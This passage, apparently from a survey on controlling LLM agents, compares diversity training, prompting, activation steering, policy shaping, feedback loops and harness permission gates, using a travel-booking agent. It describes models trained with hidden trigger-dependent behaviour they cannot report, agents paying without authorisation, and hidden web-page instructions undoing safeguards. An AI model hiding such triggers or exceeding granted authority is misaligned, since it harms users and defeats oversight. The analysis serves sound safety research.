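The same kind of training can create a hidden setting. Betley and colleagues trained models to use a codeword that depended on whether a six-digit code in the user's message began with 392 or 718. These models assigned a probability of 0.95 to the statement that their behaviour depended on an unusual feature of the message, but models trained on the same data without that dependence assigned it 0.75. The models with the hidden setting also could not identify what triggered it. A company that buys a trained model therefore cannot find all of its settings by asking it.

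### Rewarding runs that differ

Trajectory-guided Joint Policy Optimization (TJPO), a method from Fu and colleagues, rewards an agent for varying its behaviour along chosen axes. Somebody has to choose the axes, but they don't have to specify each behaviour in advance, as they would when pairing instructions with behaviour. TJPO builds on a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent attempts the same task several times, eight in these experiments, and training compares each attempt with the group's average.

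The method first computes each run's behaviour descriptor. In ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, the descriptor can be the share of the agent's moves that go to each location. Suppose the agent has to put a spray bottle in a cabinet, and the locations are the countertop, the dresser, the cabinet and the toilet. A run that visits the first three once each has the descriptor $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0)$. A run that goes to the toilet and then the cabinet has $(0, 0, 1/2, 1/2)$. The distance between these descriptors is $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. The group's diversity is the average distance over all pairs of runs.

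Adding this diversity score to every run's reward would have no effect, because training uses only each reward's difference from the average, divided by the standard deviation. If four runs have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 1, the average is 0.75 and the differences are 0.25, 0.25, −0.75 and 0.25. Adding 0.2 to every reward raises the average to 0.95 and leaves the differences unchanged.

TJPO therefore gives each run its own credit $c_i$, which is its average distance from the other runs. With $z_i$ as the descriptor of run $i$ and $G$ as the number of runs,

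$$c_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert, \qquad \tilde A_{i,t} = \hat A_{i,t} + \lambda\, \hat c_i$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is the credit after subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The ordinary advantage $\hat A_{i,t}$ measures how much better the run and its action at step $t$ did than the comparison group, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on diversity.

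Suppose the first three of those four runs take the same route and the fourth takes a route 0.71 away. The table shows the calculation with $\lambda = 0.3$, leaving out the part of the advantage that compares individual steps.

| Run | Reward | Task advantage | Credit | Standardised credit | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.24 | −0.58 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.24 | −0.58 | 0.40 |
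| 3 | 0 | −1.73 | 0.24 | −0.58 | −1.91 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.73 | 1.10 |

Training strengthens run 4 the most because it succeeded by a different route. But a run can get credit for an unusual route even if it fails. If only one of eight runs succeeds, each failed run has a task advantage of −0.38, and an unusual route can add as much as 0.79, which is enough for training to make that failure more likely. This problem matters less once an agent succeeds most of the time.

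In ALFWorld, a $\lambda$ of 0.3 raised the average distance between successful runs from 0.0858 to 0.1316, while the success rate fell from 91.6 to 90.5 per cent. Each rate comes from 1,024 runs, so chance could easily explain the drop. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 increased the distance only to 0.1356.

The change is visible in the spray-bottle task, where the ordinary agent took the same route in seven of eight runs. The TJPO agent succeeded in all eight of its runs, going straight to the toilet in three, checking the countertop first in four, and taking the ordinary agent's usual route in one.

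The choice of descriptor may affect success. When Fu and colleagues rewarded variety in the types of action instead of the locations, the success rate fell to 86.8 per cent. When the same experiment used the log-determinant measure of diversity, the rate stayed at 91.6 per cent. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

A badly chosen descriptor could also make an agent less safe. Suppose the travel agent asks before paying in seven of eight runs, and the descriptor records only whether it asks. The run that pays without permission then earns the most credit. Designers should reward variety only on axes where every value is acceptable, such as which travel sites the agent searches.

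### Keeping successful alternatives

In experiments by Ko and colleagues, DPO made agents slightly more successful but less varied. Their alternative, Direct Diversity Optimization, changes both the training data and the target.

To create the data, a program returns to as many as five points in each successful run. At each point, a much larger model proposes up to three different actions and continues the run from each one to the end. The resulting branches start from the same situation, and each is labelled as a success or a failure.

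The training target keeps several successful branches likely. Let $q_0(j)$ be the share of probability that the starting model gives to successful branch $j$, counting only successful branches. The target share is

$$q(j) = \frac{q_0(j)^\alpha}{\sum_h q_0(h)^\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the shares stay the same, and with $\alpha = 0$ they become equal. At the usual setting of 0.5, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. Training moves the model towards these shares and, like DPO, also favours successful branches over failed ones.

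Across the grid world, the rule-changing puzzles and the online shop, the method had a success rate of 76 per cent and a coverage of 0.40 distinct successful strategies per run, compared with 68 per cent and 0.31 for DPO on the same branches. Raising DPO's temperature nearly closed the gap in coverage but not in success rate.

The failed branches were also useful. An agent trained only to imitate the successful branches, with about seven times as much training, had a coverage of 0.47 in two of the settings, close to the new method's 0.50. But its success rate was only 72 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for the new method.

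Ko and colleagues also tested whether variety helps an agent recover. They replaced one action in the middle of a successful grid-world run and let the agent continue. Their agent recovered in 75.2 per cent of cases, compared with 69.7 per cent for an agent trained with DPO. Each figure comes from at most 120 runs, so the gap could be due to chance.

TJPO lets a designer choose how the agent's behaviours differ, while Direct Diversity Optimization keeps whatever successful alternatives the larger model finds, including ones that no user would care about. Direct Diversity Optimization also needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, so a travel company would have to use a simulated booking site.

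### Whether varied runs give control

A wider spread of runs gives users more options, but they must still be able to choose among them.

Fu and colleagues also tested whether a TJPO agent trained with a $\lambda$ of 0.5 avoids the places a user forbids. In a separate test on the same 15 tasks, they closed one of the two kinds of place where the agent could find the object it needed. The agent learned of the closure only if it tried to go there.

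| Condition | Ordinary agent | TJPO agent |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| User forbids a place | 77.1% | 85.4% |
| Place is closed | 77.9% | 85.4% |

An agent that ignored the user's instruction would comply at most about half the time, so both agents must have responded to it, and the TJPO agent did so more successfully.

One possible reason is that an instruction works better when the alternative is already fairly common. Suppose an agent can go to either of two places, and forbidding one adds 4 to the log-odds of going to the other. An agent that normally goes to one place in 99 per cent of runs would avoid it on request in only 36 per cent. It would almost always comply when the other place is forbidden, so its average compliance would be 68 per cent. An agent that normally splits its runs 80 to 20 would average 96 per cent. If the instruction had no effect, both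 would average 50 per cent. On this account, variety helps users control an agent that already responds to instructions, but not one that ignores them.

When a place is closed, the agent only needs another way to succeed and doesn't have to follow an instruction. This result therefore directly supports the argument that a larger repertoire helps when conditions change.

The evidence is limited. The 8.3-point gain under user restrictions amounts to 20 more successes in 240 runs, and those runs come from only 15 tasks and one trained copy of each agent. Avoiding a named place is also easier than reaching a particular level on a scale, such as asking before half of all payments.

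A travel company could combine both kinds of training, although neither team tested this. It would collect varied successful runs on a simulated booking site, discard any that broke a fixed limit, and measure the agent's behaviour in each remaining run. A program could then pair each run with a matching instruction. For example, a run with two approvals and eleven searches would get "ask before every payment and compare many options". Fine-tuning on these pairs would teach the agent which behaviour goes with which request.

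The company would need enough runs of every combination, so that the agent does not learn asking and searching as a single habit.

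## How well control holds across methods, tasks and long runs

A setting that works in one experiment may fail with another model, another task or a longer run. Most studies test one method on a few behaviours, so their results are hard to compare. Two benchmarks from September and October 2026 measure many behaviours the same way, and their results both suggest that control is less consistent than any single demonstration implies.

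### Habits in everyday tasks

AgentHabit, the September benchmark, has 23 axes, each a way in which agents differ. To find them, Song and colleagues and three language models compared 408 trajectories and proposed 716 differences, which the team then merged. Each axis has a few labels. One axis, for example, covers whether an agent asks the user questions before its first answer, after it, at both points or never.

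The team then ran 18 models three times on each of 86 everyday tasks, producing 4,644 trajectories. The agents could search the web, run Python code, ask the user questions and submit an answer. GPT-5.6 Sol simulated the user and could request up to two revisions. Qwen3.8-27B labelled every trajectory without being shown which model had produced it. Its labels matched the majority label of three human annotators in 83.5 per cent of the cases they checked, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

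A model's profile is the share of each label on each axis. If $p_{a,k}$ and $q_{a,k}$ are the shares of label $k$ on axis $a$ for two models, the similarity of their profiles is

$$S(p,q) = 1 - \frac{1}{23}\sum_{a=1}^{23}\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \lvert p_{a,k} - q_{a,k}\rvert$$

If one agent asks questions in 80 per cent of its runs and another in 30 per cent, they differ by 0.5 on that axis. Two identical profiles have a similarity of 1.

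Most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions, while Qwen and Google's models often filled gaps without saying so. When a user's requirements conflicted, GPT and Claude models generally explained the conflict and offered a workable alternative. Google's models more often changed or broke a requirement without making that clear. The smaller GPT and Claude models were partly exceptions, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 differed greatly.

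These profiles were stable across samples of tasks. Song and colleagues built a profile from a random tenth of the tasks and looked for its closest match among profiles built from the rest. The match was the same model in 80 per cent of cases and a model from the same family in 99 per cent. This does not necessarily contradict the results from the three story games, where narrative priors made personas unrecognisable from one story to the next. That test tried to identify a persona from a single run, while AgentHabit averages over several tasks and compares different models. An average can be stable even if the agent behaves quite differently when booking a flight than when handling a complaint.

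### Prompting for the rarest behaviour

Song and colleagues tested prompting on two models, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 12B. For each model, they identified the label it showed least often on each axis, added one instruction to the system prompt asking for that behaviour, and ran the model once on every task. Averaged over the 23 axes, the requested behaviour rose from 3.6 to 23.0 per cent of runs in the 31B model and from 3.3 to 21.5 per cent in the 12B model.

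The averages hide very large differences, as this selection shows:

| Requested behaviour | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the task for a loosely related topic | 1.9% → 100.0% | 4.4% → 98.8% |
| Use decorative symbols throughout | 16.5% → 98.4% | 3.2% → 96.5% |
| Ask questions both before and after the first answer | 6.3% → 52.7% | 6.1% → 61.6% |
| Search the web only after the first answer | 4.3% → 37.2% | 4.7% → 28.3% |
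| Cite sources throughout | 4.1% → 6.6% | 3.2% → 8.5% |
| Run code mainly to check a finished answer | 0.4% → 1.2% | 0.6% → 1.9% |

The top two rows account for 40 per cent of the larger model's total gain and 45 per cent of the smaller one's. Over the other 21 axes, the average gain was only 13 percentage points for the larger model and 11 for the smaller.

The 31B model also had trouble keeping to a set range of searches. When the prompt told it to make between four and eight, the share of runs with a moderate number of searches rose only from 11 to 24 per cent. A designer who writes "make two to eight searches for each booking" should therefore have the harness count them.

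The choice of targets makes prompting look weaker than it might be in ordinary use. The target behaviours were rare to begin with, at an average of 3.6 per cent. If the averages described a single behaviour, the instruction would have added about 2.1 to its log-odds, enough to raise a behaviour from 50 to 89 per cent. Some targets are also possible only in certain situations. For example, an agent can restore a forgotten requirement after a reminder only if the user gives one, so no prompt could bring that behaviour to 100 per cent. Post-training probably discourages a few of the targets, such as claiming to have checked a result without showing the check.

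That last explanation is only partial, because abandoning the user's task is surely discouraged too, and the models did it almost every time. The test used one wording for each target and two models from one family. The two models' gains had a correlation of 0.909, which suggests that a designer can learn something about one model by testing another from the same family. However, the two extreme axes inflate that figure, and the rank correlation across the axes was lower, at 0.694.

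Side effects seem to have been small. On the other 22 axes, label shares shifted by an average of 0.10 in both models, compared with 0.29 and 0.28 on the requested axis. The instruction to drop the task alone caused about a quarter of the shift on the other axes, because an agent that changes the subject also behaves differently in nearly every other way. Much of the rest could be chance. Even if nothing had changed, two independent samples of 86 and 258 runs, the sizes compared here, would differ by about 0.09 on an axis with four equally common labels.

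### Training towards another model's habits

Song and colleagues also tried to train Gemma 4 12B to behave like Claude Opus 5, the model whose profile was furthest from Gemma's. They trained one version with supervised fine-tuning on 258 Opus trajectories and another with DPO on 774 pairs, each matching a preferred Opus run with a rejected Gemma run. They tested both versions on 17 new tasks.

Similarity to Opus was 0.604 before training, 0.601 after fine-tuning and 0.607 after DPO. Neither change was statistically significant, and even at the favourable end of its confidence interval, DPO would close less than a tenth of the gap.

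This experiment can't show that habits are hard to train, because the training may have been too light to change anything. Fine-tuning made only 27 updates to the model and DPO made 75, both through a small set of added weights. Afterwards, the two versions had similarities of 0.908 and 0.932 to the original Gemma. Two sets of 51 runs from an unchanged model would also score below 1, perhaps not much above these figures. Gemma was also the only model in the benchmark that the team had the computing power to train. The training data mixed 23 axes together without indicating which of Opus's habits mattered.

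Data built around one preference give a better test. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) starts with a utility function that describes how a user feels about risk. A program computes which lottery that user would choose from each of many random pairs, and these choices are used to train the model. Suppose a user values $x$ dollars at $\sqrt{x}$. A guaranteed $100 is worth 10, while an even chance of $250 or nothing is worth $0.5 \times \sqrt{250} \approx 7.9$. The correct choice in the training example is therefore the guaranteed $100, although the gamble pays $125 on average.

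The three researchers compared this kind of training with prompting and with giving examples in the prompt, and concluded that training changed risk preferences most effectively and stably. Prompting shifted them in the intended direction but gave little control over how far. On a 13-item questionnaire about financial risk, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 14.7 with cautious prompts, 25.6 with neutral ones and 42.2 with aggressive ones. Its pretrained version ranged only from 21.4 to 31.2, so post-training had made the model easier to push in either direction. The researchers tested small models on questionnaires and did not test agents that spend money.

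### Steering activations

ControlLM took its steering direction from the average difference between opposite statements, and many later methods do the same with other examples. Researchers can also train a linear probe to separate examples that show the wanted behaviour from those that do not, and use the probe's weights as the direction.

A third method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activations as a long list of feature values, most of them zero. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. They can then increase the value of a feature such as "risk-taking" and convert the list back into activations.

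*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared six such methods with plain prompting on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. One part required responses to follow a simple format rule, such as containing no commas or ending with a fixed sentence. The models complied in 90 to 96 per cent of cases when the rule was in the prompt. When the model saw only the user's question and steering had to supply the rule, the best method complied in 28 to 39 per cent of cases, and no steering method ever produced the fixed sentence.

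Another part tested how well an agent chooses between calling a tool, asking for missing information and declining because no tool fits. This is similar to the travel agent's choice between booking and asking. Prompting raised Gemma's rate of correct decisions from 39 to 66 per cent, while the best steering method raised it to 46 per cent. On Qwen, prompting and the best steering method were about equal.

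Steering can also make models less accurate at the task. Cai and colleagues asked models to reason more briefly about mathematics problems. A prompt shortened Llama's reasoning by 30 per cent and lowered its accuracy from 50.6 to 47.2 per cent. The strongest steering method shortened it by 23 per cent and lowered accuracy to 33.8 per cent. On Qwen, steering barely shortened the reasoning, while a prompt shortened it by 42 per cent.

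*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* helps to explain when steering falls short. Its benchmark, SteerEval, sets the same goal at three levels of detail. The model should express autonomy at the first level, do so by describing its own choices at the second, and include the word "self-authored" at the third. A judge model gives separate scores from 0 to 4 for the concept, for following the user's request and for fluency, which are then combined into one score. The table gives the personality results for Gemma-2-9B.

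| Method | Broad goal | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 2.99 | 3.17 |
| Steering with the difference of averages | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Steering with a trained direction | 3.04 | 2.12 |

Steering matched prompting on the broad goal but did much worse at producing the exact word. Increasing the steering strength did not fix this, because beyond a moderate level the responses became less fluent and less relevant. Prompting may do better here because a prompt can include the required word, whereas a direction averaged over many examples keeps mostly what those examples have in common.

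Steering works better when the target is a matter of degree. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B a choice between 50 tokens for certain and an even chance of winning $n$ tokens or nothing. A risk-neutral player switches to the gamble when $n$ passes 100, while the unsteered model switched at about 125.

Describing the agent as "barely risky" had no effect. "Slightly risky" made it gamble at 20 to 25 tokens, when the gamble was worth about 10 to 13 on average. Worked examples did no better, and the switching point stayed between 97 and 101 regardless of the share that showed the gamble being chosen. A linear probe let the team place the switching point almost anywhere between 30 and 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2.

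This is the most precise control of a decision in any of these studies, but the comparison with prompting gave the probe an advantage. The team trained it on the model's own choices in the same game, then tuned its strength for each target. None of the prompts stated a threshold, such as "take the gamble if the prize is above 80 tokens", and one that did might have worked just as well. The tuned probe may not carry over to other decisions, since the directions that Kocielnik and colleagues took from one risk game largely failed in another.

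Prompting was stronger in Fan and colleagues' other tasks. When the model decided whether to accept an unequal split of 100 tokens, worked examples with reasoning gradually shifted its threshold from about 10 to 40. When it listed uses for a brick, asking it to reason first raised its creativity score by 1.52 points on a 10-point scale, while turning up creativity features lowered the score by 0.23.

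A travel company does better to start with a prompt whenever it can describe the behaviour it wants in words. Steering is worth trying for a trait such as general caution, if the company runs its own model and can measure caution to tune the steering.

### Changing the choice of action

A designer can also leave the model alone and adjust its choice at the last moment. Test-time policy shaping mixes the agent's action probabilities with those of a second model that scores actions for the wanted behaviour:

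$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{scorer}}(a)$$

The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0, where the agent decides alone, to 1, where the scorer does. Suppose the travel agent is about to act, and the scorer dislikes unapproved payments:

| Action | Agent | Scorer | Mixture at $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay now | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.375 |
| Ask first | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.375 |
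| Search again | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.250 |

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten text games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels choices involving deception, killing, stealing and other harms. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning on each game to earn points and picked from a fixed list of actions, so it was not an LLM agent in the usual sense. The scorers were small classifiers, each trained on other games to recognise one kind of harm, and they averaged 89 per cent accuracy.

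Harm scores are scaled so that random play gets 100. The original agent scored 162 for killing and earned 29.7 per cent of the available points. With a scorer against killing, the killing score fell to 101 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and to 50 at $\alpha = 1$. Points, averaged over the different scorers, fell to 15.6 per cent at $\alpha = 0.5$ and to 11.9 per cent, the same as random play, at $\alpha = 1$. Agents that killed less also tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the alternative to killing in the games was often a milder wrong.

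The paper presents the method as better aligned than earlier ones, but it compares less favourably with training. An agent trained from the start with a penalty for harmful actions kept 27.7 per cent of the points and had a total violation score of 106. The shaped agent at $\alpha = 0.5$ had a slightly lower violation score of 100, but little more than half as many points as the trained agent. Unlike training from the start, shaping can be added to a finished agent, and the designer can change $\alpha$ at any time. Anyone else with access can also use shaping to increase harmful behaviour, and Mujtaba and colleagues used it to make the trained agent more harmful again.

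An LLM agent writes its actions as free-form text, so a harness would have to sample several proposed actions and score them. The scorer's input would also need to include enough of the run to show what the user had approved.

### The methods side by side

The studies use different models and scales, so the rows below are not a ranking.

| Study | Method | Behaviour | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
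| Song and colleagues | Prompt | Rarest label on 23 axes (31B model) | 3.6% → 23.0% | Average shift of 0.10 on other axes, some of it chance |
| Song and colleagues | Light fine-tuning or DPO | Similarity to Opus | None | Training, with no clear benefit |
| Wang and colleagues | Prompt | Risk questionnaire (Llama, tuned) | Scores from 14.7 to 42.2 | Little control over the amount |
| Cai and colleagues | Prompt | Shorter reasoning (Llama) | 30% shorter | 3.4 points of accuracy |
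| Cai and colleagues | Activation steering | Shorter reasoning (Llama) | 23% shorter | 16.8 points of accuracy |
| Fan and colleagues | Activation steering with a probe | Point at which the agent gambles | Any target from 30 to 200, within about 2 | Labelled choices, tuning, access to activations |
| Mujtaba and colleagues | Policy shaping, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Killing in games | 162 → 101 | About half of the points |

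Several of the side effects are large, and studies that measure only the targeted behaviour would have missed them. Most of the models are small, and some are several years old. The comparison of prompting with activation steering, for example, used open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

### Measuring and adjusting again

Fan and colleagues got their precision by trying a strength, measuring where the agent switched, and trying again. Engineers call this closed-loop control, in contrast to open-loop control, where the designer picks a setting once and doesn't adjust it based on the result. Closed-loop control works with any adjustable setting, including a numbered level in a prompt or the $\alpha$ in policy shaping.

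The simplest rule changes the setting in proportion to the miss. If $s_k$ is the setting in round $k$, $y_k$ the measured behaviour, $y^*$ the target and $g$ a chosen step size, then

$$s_{k+1} = s_k + g\,(y^* - y_k)$$

Suppose the company wants the travel agent to ask before 40 per cent of payments, and that a setting of $s$ between 0 and 1 produces an approval rate of $0.1 + 0.4s$. The company doesn't know this formula. It starts at $s = 0.4$ and measures a rate of 0.26, which is 0.14 too low. With $g = 2$, the next setting is 0.68, which gives 0.372, and the one after that gives 0.394.

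Each round multiplies the error by $1 - 0.4g$, where $g$ is the step size. With $g = 1$, the error shrinks slowly, by 40 per cent a round. With $g = 6$, the factor is −1.4, so the rate overshoots the target by more each round until the setting hits its limits.

Changing the step size doesn't help if the agent can't reach the target. This agent's approval rate can't exceed 0.5, so a traveller who wants 0.9 needs a different prompt or more training. Noise also limits the loop. Twenty payments are too few to tell the initial miss from chance, while 600 reduce the standard error to 0.02. A single trip with two bookings provides far too little data, so the company should run the loop on test trips or on pooled data from many customers, and again whenever it changes the model.

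The loop will also optimize for whatever it measures. If the company tuned the agent to reduce complaints about interruptions, the approval rate could fall until the agent stopped asking about expensive bookings. The loop needs fixed bounds on the setting and a check on the other axes in every round. The measurement should come from the payment records, not the agent's own account.

### From one decision to a long run

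Controlling an agent's first decision does not guarantee control over what follows. For example, an agent might correctly ask for a traveller's dates and then book the wrong ones. RealControlBench shows this gap over two turns. On Qwen, one steering method got the first decision right slightly more often than prompting did, 42.0 per cent of the time against 40.5. The test then supplied the missing detail or tool, and the agent had to finish the job. The steered agent succeeded in 16.3 per cent of cases, against 24.5 per cent for the prompted one.

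Cai and colleagues also ran 600 longer conversations in which tools changed a simulated environment, so each step depended on earlier ones. The highest success rate for any method on any of the three models was 10.5 per cent. Prompting reached 9.5 per cent on the same model, or six fewer conversations. Without steering, the model succeeded in 8.3 per cent, so most of these failures reflect a lack of competence, and larger current models would surely do better. These results show that gains in single decisions can almost vanish when success depends on a whole series of steps.

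Part of the reason is that small chances of a lapse add up over a run. Lapses could also become more likely as the run goes on, because the model reads its own earlier actions, so one payment without approval can serve as an example for the next. The instruction also becomes a smaller part of the text.

Harnesses add a further risk when they replace old steps with a summary to shorten a long history. Suppose the traveller writes "show me the options, but don't cancel anything yet", and the agent then reads 200 hotel reviews. If the summary leaves out the instruction not to cancel, the model can't obey it. The harness should store such restrictions separately and include them in every prompt.

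Agents lose requirements even in short exchanges. In AgentHabit's runs without added instructions, the judge found that the model had dropped one of the user's requirements and restored it only after a reminder in about 7 per cent of labels for the 31B model and 10 per cent for the 12B model. Because each run has at most two revisions, the benchmark can't show what happens over hours of unattended work, and neither can the other studies here. Anyone relying on a setting for that long would need to test it at that length.

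### Why a style can hold when a limit fails

An LLM travel agent might keep to a brief, friendly style in every message but occasionally pay for something the traveller never authorised. The instructions on style and spending look alike in a prompt, but one covers how the agent writes and the other covers what it may pay for.

Tasks differ in how much failure people can accept. If 2 per cent of messages are too long, nobody minds. If 2 per cent of payments exceed the agent's authority, a company that handles 1,000 payments a day has 20 disputes to settle daily. Prompting that raises the rate of a desired behaviour from 5 to 95 per cent is therefore excellent for controlling style but poor for controlling spending.

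A style also applies to nearly every message, so the model gets constant practice and a designer sees quickly whether it works. A limit matters only at certain moments, often when breaking it would help the agent complete the task. For example, an agent booking a trip has most reason to exceed the budget when every hotel within it is full, and a test on easy trips would never produce that conflict.

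To stay within its authority, an agent must judge what the user permitted and whether the next action falls inside it. "Sort out the hotel", for example, may or may not include cancelling the old booking. Using more symbols, which Gemma did in almost every run, takes no such judgement. Cai and colleagues tested a related skill by asking models to label an agent's next command as safe or unsafe, given the history of the run. Even with the best prompt or steering method, the three small models were right between 48 and 51 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. The scoring counted unreadable answers as wrong, which makes the models look somewhat worse than they were.

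Text can also remove good behaviour more easily than it adds it. One added instruction made Gemma abandon the user's task in almost every run, while another failed to make it cite its sources. The models were following their system prompt in both cases. This suggests that a careless instruction from a company, or one hidden in a web page that the agent mistakes for a legitimate instruction, could undo a safeguard that took much work to establish. Emergent misalignment shows that safeguards acquired in training can also be undone.

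Policy shaping has the same weakness, and here it is easy to calculate. Mixing probabilities makes an action rarer, but ruling it out requires blocking it. The mixture gives every action a probability of at least $(1-\alpha)P_{\text{agent}}(a)$. In the travel example, the agent would still pay without asking in 37.5 per cent of cases at $\alpha = 0.5$ and in 5 per cent at $\alpha = 1$.

### Permissions outside the model

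The harness carries out every action, so it can also block actions. For payments, the harness could create an approval record when the traveller taps "yes". The record would list the booking, the maximum price and an expiry time. The payment tool would reject any request without a matching record, and the agent would have no tool for writing one. Even if the agent misunderstood the traveller, forgot the instruction or followed a hidden one, a payment without a matching record would fail.

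If a traveller says "go ahead and book", the harness could issue a broader record covering one return flight and one hotel for up to €600 in total. Designers can then still choose how often the agent asks, while its bookings stay within what the traveller agreed to. Cancellations need such a record too, because they can cost as much as a purchase. The agent does not need the booking and cancelling tools while it is only comparing options. The stop button should also withdraw the agent's access to the payment and booking systems, so that it works whatever the model does next.

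Suppose the model attempts an unauthorised payment on 2 per cent of trips, and the gate wrongly lets through one attempt in 500. If the two failures were independent, one trip in 25,000 would end in an unauthorised payment. They probably aren't fully independent, because the unusual cases that confuse a model are also the ones that whoever writes the gate's rules is likely to overlook. The gate also has to cover every way of paying. An agent that can fill in web forms could buy a ticket directly from the airline, so the card details must stay behind the gate, out of the text the model reads.

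Permissions don't make the agent behave well, and a company still has to use prompts, training and tests to manage the agent's choices within the €600. A gate that refuses too much will also annoy travellers and tempt the company to loosen it. But unlike the other methods, the gate records every request it refuses. If the agent tries to pay without approval more often after an update, the company will see this in the log before any traveller loses money.
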